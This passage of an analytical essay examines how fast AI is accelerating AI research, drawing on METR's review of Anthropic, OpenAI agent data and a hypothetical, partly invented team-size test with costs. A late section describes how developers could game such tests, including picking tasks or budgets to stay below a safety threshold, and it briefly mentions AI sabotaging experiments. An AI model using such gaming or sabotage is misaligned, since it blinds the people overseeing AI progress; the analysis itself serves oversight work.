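Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. That analysis would have been especially useful for deciding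 between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

A doubling seems more likely than no acceleration, but the public benchmark scores alone don't justify much confidence in the exact figure. The result surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

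### How much labour does a doubling take?

Cotra works backwards from the pace of progress at Anthropic to the research labour behind it. If AI has roughly doubled the pace, it must have increased the labour by much more.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power and algorithms together improve 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still grows only the usual threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If algorithms accounted for more than half of the original progress, they would need to speed up somewhat less. Cotra allows for this, and for other causes of the acceleration, by using a range of two to three times.

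She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally for improving algorithms, which corresponds to a σ of 1. Algorithms then improve in proportion to the square root of labour, so making them improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. After several months of faster progress, the easiest discoveries have also been made, and Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about ten times the labour to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

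Cotra means ten times the speed, and hiring ten times the people would achieve less. With her assumptions, and leaving out the loss of easy discoveries, the difference looks like this:

| | 10 times the people, λ = 0.4 | 10 times the people, λ = 0.7 | Same people, 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective labour | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Overall AI progress, if algorithms were half of it | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

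A system worth nine times a company's existing staff might therefore speed up AI progress by as little as 30%.

The calculation also shows why an acceleration is hard to convert into a number of people. To get four to nine times the effective labour by hiring, Anthropic would need 7 to 23 times its research staff if the exponent is 0.7, and 32 to 243 times if it is 0.4. The same doubling of progress could therefore correspond to a team of anywhere from 7,000 to 243,000 people for every 1,000 researchers.

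If σ were close to zero, no amount of labour could have caused the doubling without more experiments. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, as long as Anthropic didn't also greatly increase its computing power for experiments. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule that out, because training compute is a separate quantity.

Other evidence about Anthropic's researchers fits a smaller gain. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher can do. If they had exactly doubled it, the same assumptions would give only about a 20% increase in overall progress. Whether AI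 has multiplied Anthropic's labour by two or by ten accounts for the difference between Greenblatt's old forecast and METR's estimate.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models.

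Because of this unevenness, the productivity gain depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose a researcher gives an agent every task, redoes the failed ones, and spends no time on instructions or checking. If all the work were monitoring, it would take 21% of the usual time, making the researcher nearly five times as productive. If it were all serving code, it would take 75% of the usual time, making the researcher a third more productive. With equal amounts of both, the researcher would be about twice as productive. Real gains are smaller because instructions and checking take time, and because a project includes work that researchers don't give to an agent. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

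The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If a researcher cost the company $600,000 (an invented figure) for 250 working days, this would equal the daily cost of one researcher. That match would not show that AI had doubled OpenAI's research staff.

But spending measures what the AI costs, not what it achieves. If OpenAI halved its list prices, the same agents would do the same work for $1,200 a day, but they would count as half an extra researcher instead of one. Spending also includes failed attempts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use far more than others, up to $23,000 a day, which is nearly ten times the median. It seems very unlikely that those researchers all get ten times as much from AI. Spending could also understate the AI's value, since a company might pay $100,000 for an idea that cost an agent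 $50 to find.

The number of agents running is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, but one may be watching a training run, another repeating a failed attempt, and a third waiting for someone to read its results. Ten agents could do the work of ten engineers for an hour and then nothing useful for the rest of the day.

### Do benchmark horizons exaggerate?

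Naam argues that benchmark horizons give a misleading picture of AI research. The 80% horizons he extrapolated from a capability index were 33 to 41 times as long as the companies' internal ones. For the best models of 1 September, his extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

One can test this without the capability index. METR's best measured horizon is 27 hours at a 50% success rate. If its 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, the best 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's. So Naam's gap doesn't come mainly from his extrapolation.

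The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably about two and a half hours. METR's is only about ten times as long. OpenAI's agents therefore do much better on long tasks than their 12-minute horizon suggests, but they fail at some very short ones.

Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks are impossible, which could explain part of the pattern. An agent can't repair a program if the fault is in a machine it can't access, however short the task looks. If 15% of tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, this would reduce the 80% horizon from a fifth of the 50% horizon to a twenty-fifth. The 50% horizon itself would fall by only a third. Correcting for this would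 reduce the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's to a factor of between five and eight at both success rates.

That is still a large gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. Naam seems right that nobody should put a benchmark horizon straight into a forecast of research speed. He also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. His comparison can't rule this out because it has little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI.

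His argument also doesn't contradict METR's estimate of a doubling. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved in different periods, so its estimate doesn't rely on time horizons. Short horizons are also compatible with a large gain in labour, because an agent that can reliably do only 12-minute jobs could still save a researcher most of the day if the jobs are easy to specify and check. It would save very little time if the researcher had to read every result closely.

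### Judgement and slow feedback

Research also requires deciding what is worth doing, and METR has found that models are weaker at this. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use this method to improve how models choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

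Slow feedback makes judgement hard to measure as well as hard to train. Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November update. Evaluating research directions properly might require following each one for a year, and by then the model being tested would be obsolete.

Weak judgement could hold back a very large AI team. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. As an extreme case, suppose people have to make all the judgements, which take 20% of their time, and AI does everything else 100 times as fast. The work would then take 20.8% of the original time, so research would go 4.8 times as fast. Making the AI another 100 times faster would raise this only to about 5 times the original speed.

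An AI team can compensate for poor judgement by trying more ideas, but this uses more computing power. If it has to test ten ideas to find the one an experienced researcher would have tried first, it needs ten times as many experiments. A company with spare chips might accept this, but one already short of chips could make less progress with the AI team than with a few good researchers.

On the other hand, METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, so human judgement may not be scarce enough to stop progress accelerating over the next year. A researcher whose agents do all the programming has more time to choose between ideas. Judgement would become a serious limit only when it took up most of the working day.

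### When would team size predict acceleration?

Equivalent team size would be most useful as a forecast when a shortage of labour holds up research. If researchers have good ideas that nobody has had time to program, and chips available to test them, a system equivalent to 1,000 more engineers should speed things up noticeably. The number of engineers added matters less than its size relative to the existing staff, since 1,000 more would be a huge addition to a staff of 100 but a minor one to a staff of 10,000.

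The forecast would be much too high if the AI's equivalent team size was measured on programming tasks and the company was short of judgement or chips. It would also be too high if someone treated the team size as a speed multiplier.

Team size could also give too low a forecast, because an AI workforce can grow as a result of its own research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run is

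$$\frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where *K*ᵢₙf is the computing power for running them and *c* is the computing power one copy needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A thousand human researchers who double the efficiency of their algorithms are still a thousand researchers, while a thousand AI researchers become two thousand.

Whether this leads to lasting acceleration depends on φ as well as the parallelisation penalty. If labour and computing power substitute easily and AI can do all the research, progress keeps accelerating as long as

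$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

With λ at 0.4, the condition holds if φ is above 0.6, so a large parallelisation penalty doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of this ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, though from limited data. If σ is below 1, φ would have to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

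AI can't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. They published this in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. At 9%, a company with a large AI workforce could see progress accelerate once, then slow again unless it kept adding chips or staff.

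## How could an equivalent team be measured in practice?

The most direct way to measure an AI system's equivalent team size is to give the same tasks and deadline to the AI and to human teams of several sizes. The test described here is one example. Its design and results are invented, but the AI prices and the evidence on human timings come from published work.

### Twelve tasks and 48 people

The testers write 12 software and research tasks whose results a program can score. Each would take one person between 16 and 128 hours. Six are easy to divide, such as translating the modules of a large program into another language. The other six have a long critical path, such as tuning a system when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Both sets cover the same range of total work, so the testers can distinguish the effect of a task being hard to divide from the effect of its length.

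The people get 16 working hours over two days, and the AI gets 16 hours of elapsed time. The 48 participants form six groups of eight. On each task, three groups stay whole, and each of the other three splits into a team of four, a pair and two people working alone. On the next task, the groups swap roles. Each task gets three attempts by every size of team and six by individuals. Nobody sees a task twice, and the members of a group get to know one another. The same people work in teams of every size, so the large teams can't win just by having better members.

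*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, describes similar precautions for individuals. Its 24 human experts all had research experience directly related to their tasks, and the organisers paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same limits on time and computing power. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt as its standard, but a team test should count every attempt, because the best of six individuals would have an unfair advantage over the best of three teams.

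The testers also have to decide whether people may use AI. *TasteVal* gave all its experts the same model to write code but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Banning AI entirely could distort the sample of people and tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some developers refused to join its trial of AI coding tools, or kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work.

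On the AI side, the testers run 1, 4 and 16 agents, each with a full budget. They then run 4 and 16 agents that share one agent's budget, to show how much of the swarm's advantage comes from its larger total budget. They run each arrangement five times per task.

### Reading off the team size

The testers can extend METR's curve by adding the number of people, *n*:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h_1+\lambda\log n-\log W)\big)$$

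Here *p* is the chance of finishing by the deadline and *W* is the task's total work. One person succeeds half the time when *W* equals *h*₁. A team of *n* succeeds half the time when *W* equals *h*₁ × *n* to the power of λ. If λ is 1, twice as many people can do twice as much work by the deadline, and if it is 0, extra people don't help. The testers fit λ separately for the two kinds of task. They also find *h*ₐᵢ, the total work at which the AI succeeds half the time. The equivalent team size is then

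$$N=\left(\frac{h_{\text{AI}}}{h_1}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

rounded up to a whole person. The table shows an invented result, with λ at 0.8 for the tasks that divide easily and 0.3 for the others. The entries are the total work at which half the attempts succeed.

| Who attempts the tasks | Easily divided tasks | Tasks with a long critical path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 people | 28 | 20 |
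| 4 people | 49 | 24 |
| 8 people | 84 | 30 |
| 1 agent | 27 | 25 |
| 16 agents | 60 | 25 |

A single agent is equivalent to two people on the easily divided tasks and five on the others, where extra people add little. Running 16 agents raises the equivalent team to six people on the easily divided tasks but leaves it at five on the others. Averaging the results across both kinds of task would hide this difference.

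The second number is also much less certain. The single agent would be equivalent to 10 people if λ were 0.2 instead of 0.3, and to 4 people if λ were 0.4. The test also provides little information about very large teams. The formula would give a team size of 10 for an AI that reached 100 hours on the easily divided tasks, but no team of 10 took part, so the testers should report "more than eight".

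The choice of curve also affects the result. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared several curves and found that those with the same β for every model best predicted performance on unseen tasks. It also found that occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort the result. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. A team test should therefore use one β for everybody and leave out trivial tasks.

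### What it would cost

No published rate fits this mix of people, so the calculation uses an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Preparation is four hours per person per task, the low end of *TasteVal*'s range. The AI prices come from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long jobs in a computer terminal. Models in that test cost an average of $48.40 per task, while GPT-6 Astra averaged $664 on the tasks it failed. Together, the five arrangements use 23 full agent budgets.

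| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by people | 12 tasks × 48 people × 16 hours × $100 | $921,600 |
| Preparation | 12 × 48 × 4 hours × $100 | $230,400 |
| AI runs at the average price | 12 × 5 runs × 23 budgets × $48.40 | $66,792 |
| AI runs at Astra's price for failures | 12 × 5 × 23 × $664 | $916,320 |

The total is between $1.2 million and $2.1 million, excluding pay for the people who write the tasks and run the test. Simpler tests cost far less. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that having one person attempt each of its 110 office tasks would cost $4,950, at three hours per task and $15 an hour.

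Even a $2 million study would give only a fairly rough answer, because teams of each size would make just 18 attempts at each kind of task. If half of those attempts succeed, the 95% margin of error is about ±23 percentage points, and larger if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Halving the margin would take four times as many attempts, which would cost $4.6 million for the people alone.

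Extending the deadline to a month per task would raise the cost of the human attempts to $9.6 million and make them take a year, by which time the AI being tested would be out of date. However, the testers could reuse the human results for later models as long as the tasks stayed secret and hard enough, and would then pay only for the new AI runs.

### Too few timings of one person

METR has struggled to get enough human timings even for people working alone. In his January note for METR, Kwa called both writing the tasks and timing people "super expensive". In the original suite, Kwa and colleagues had human timings for 148 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for 21. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length, and people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute.

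The shortage is worst for long tasks. Even the much longer ones that METR added in November have estimated lengths, according to Newsroom America.

METR's March note also measured how unreliable the times are. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they look, because some of them appear that long only because of an error. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size.

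ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 included the uncertainty in human times in the final results, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons, whereas METR's correction lowers them. The doubling time hardly changed, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. The doubling time could still change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

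These errors should affect equivalent team size less, since people and AI attempt the same tasks. If every task were half as long as the testers thought, *h*ₐᵢ and *h*₁ would both halve and the team size would stay the same. An AI that succeeds as often as teams of four on every task is equivalent to four people, however long the tasks are. The testers could therefore use rough estimates of total work and spend their money on teams instead.

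### Cheaper substitutes

Experts could estimate each task's critical path, and the testers could calculate the team size from that. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts estimated that 96 tasks from consulting, banking and law would take 1.70 hours on average. Other experts then carried out the tasks in an average of 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. That would be a small error for a time horizon, but it could greatly change the team size. If an AI finishes a 1,000-hour task in 50 hours and the critical path is 40 hours, Brent's upper limit gives an equivalent team of 96 people. If experts put the critical path 24% too high, at 49.6 hours, the limit gives more than 2,000. Experts may also be worse at estimating a critical path than total time, since they have to imagine how a team would share the work.

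Project records cost little to collect and cover months of real work. But they show only the team a manager chose, and managers tend to put more people on projects that are large or late. The records can't show whether half as many people would have finished on time. Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same records, as the open-source studies found.

Relays of people on short shifts don't require a coordinated team, but they measure how much is lost when one person hands work to the next. They also show which tasks a newcomer can pick up quickly, which gives some idea of how well those tasks divide. Because only one person works at a time, relays can't show how much sooner several people working at once would finish.

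The testers could also vary only the number of agents, which costs no more than the AI runs above. If 16 agents finish no sooner than one, the task may have a long critical path, or the agents may work together badly. The agents' results could also differ from a human team's because copies of a model repeat one another's mistakes.

A sensible compromise would be to choose four tasks using expert estimates and agent runs, then test people on those tasks. The human attempts would take 3,072 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for the timings in METR's original paper.

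### How a developer could game the result

The simplest way for a developer to get a large equivalent team size is to choose tasks that are easy to divide. If a thousand agents each check a separate document as fast as a person would, they are equivalent to a thousand people, but this is little evidence of whether they could build a program together. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a developer could also pick long tasks that suit its model. Outsiders should choose the tasks and report the results for each kind of task separately.

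With no limit on spending, a developer could also improve a system's results by running it many times. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time. Leaving out the failures would understate the cost. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Astra cost an average of $101 on the tasks it solved, but $838 per solved task when failures were included. One reasonable cap on spending would be the wages of the largest human team, which come to $12,800 for eight people over 16 hours.

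Weak human teams make an AI look better too. METR says its human times probably overstate what an expert would need in their normal job, where they already know the code. Members of a new team also don't know how to work together. If this lowered λ on the easily divided tasks from 0.8 to 0.5, the 16 agents in the example would be equivalent to 15 people instead of six, even though their own performance hadn't changed. Testers should publish the participants' experience and how long each team had worked together.

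Training on similar tasks is harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. The topics were public, and solving one or two more tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably. A test with 12 tasks would be even easier to influence this way. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

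A company that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could instead choose tasks that are hard to divide, give the agents a small budget and hire excellent teams that have worked together for years.

### Tracking automation directly

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. One is close to the team test, since it compares people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. Most of the others come from a company's own records or staff surveys.

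| What the company tracks | What could signal automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Fewer people do the same research | Staff may grow until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Researchers' time | More hours spent directing and checking AI | The company's priorities may have changed |
| Use of computing power | A larger share runs AI for the company's own staff | More efficient models need less power |
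| Computing as a share of research spending | Spending shifts from wages to chips | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| What AI may do without approval | AI may launch training runs or change important code | Human approval may be a formality |
| Defects in AI-written work | People miss more errors | Existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes |

Computing's share of a company's spending can rise without any automation. If a company spends $600 million on researchers and $1.4 billion on computing, computing is 70% of the total. Spending another $1 billion on a larger training run would raise this to 80%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measurements. They think companies could report staff numbers, computing use and spending fairly easily, because they already keep most of the records. Outsiders could start by estimating staff numbers and computing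 use from public sources.

The team test would probably give the earliest warning that AI could replace a research team, because testers can run it on a new model before the company has reorganised its work. By contrast, Chan and colleagues say that many of their measurements show only automation that has already happened. Staff numbers could be especially slow to change, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them.

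Other changes would appear first in company records, which could show that AI had started making important decisions, that reviewers were missing its mistakes, or that it had tried to sabotage an experiment. A two-day test would miss all of these. The records also cover work that is hard to turn into tasks, such as watching a training run for weeks.

Neither method would necessarily give much warning of a sudden acceleration. If AI did all the research except choosing its direction, the records could show a lot of automation while progress barely changed. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the choice of direction too could speed up research dramatically but hardly change their measurements. The team test would detect this acceleration only if one of the tasks required the AI to choose a direction.

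Access is also a problem, because a company can keep its records out of a published report, as Anthropic did with much of the assessment by METR. Readers of the public version may also disagree about what it means. Cotra thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic said in its stock market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders could run a team test on any public model and publish everything except the tasks, but they would still need a company's permission to test its internal models, which are often more capable.
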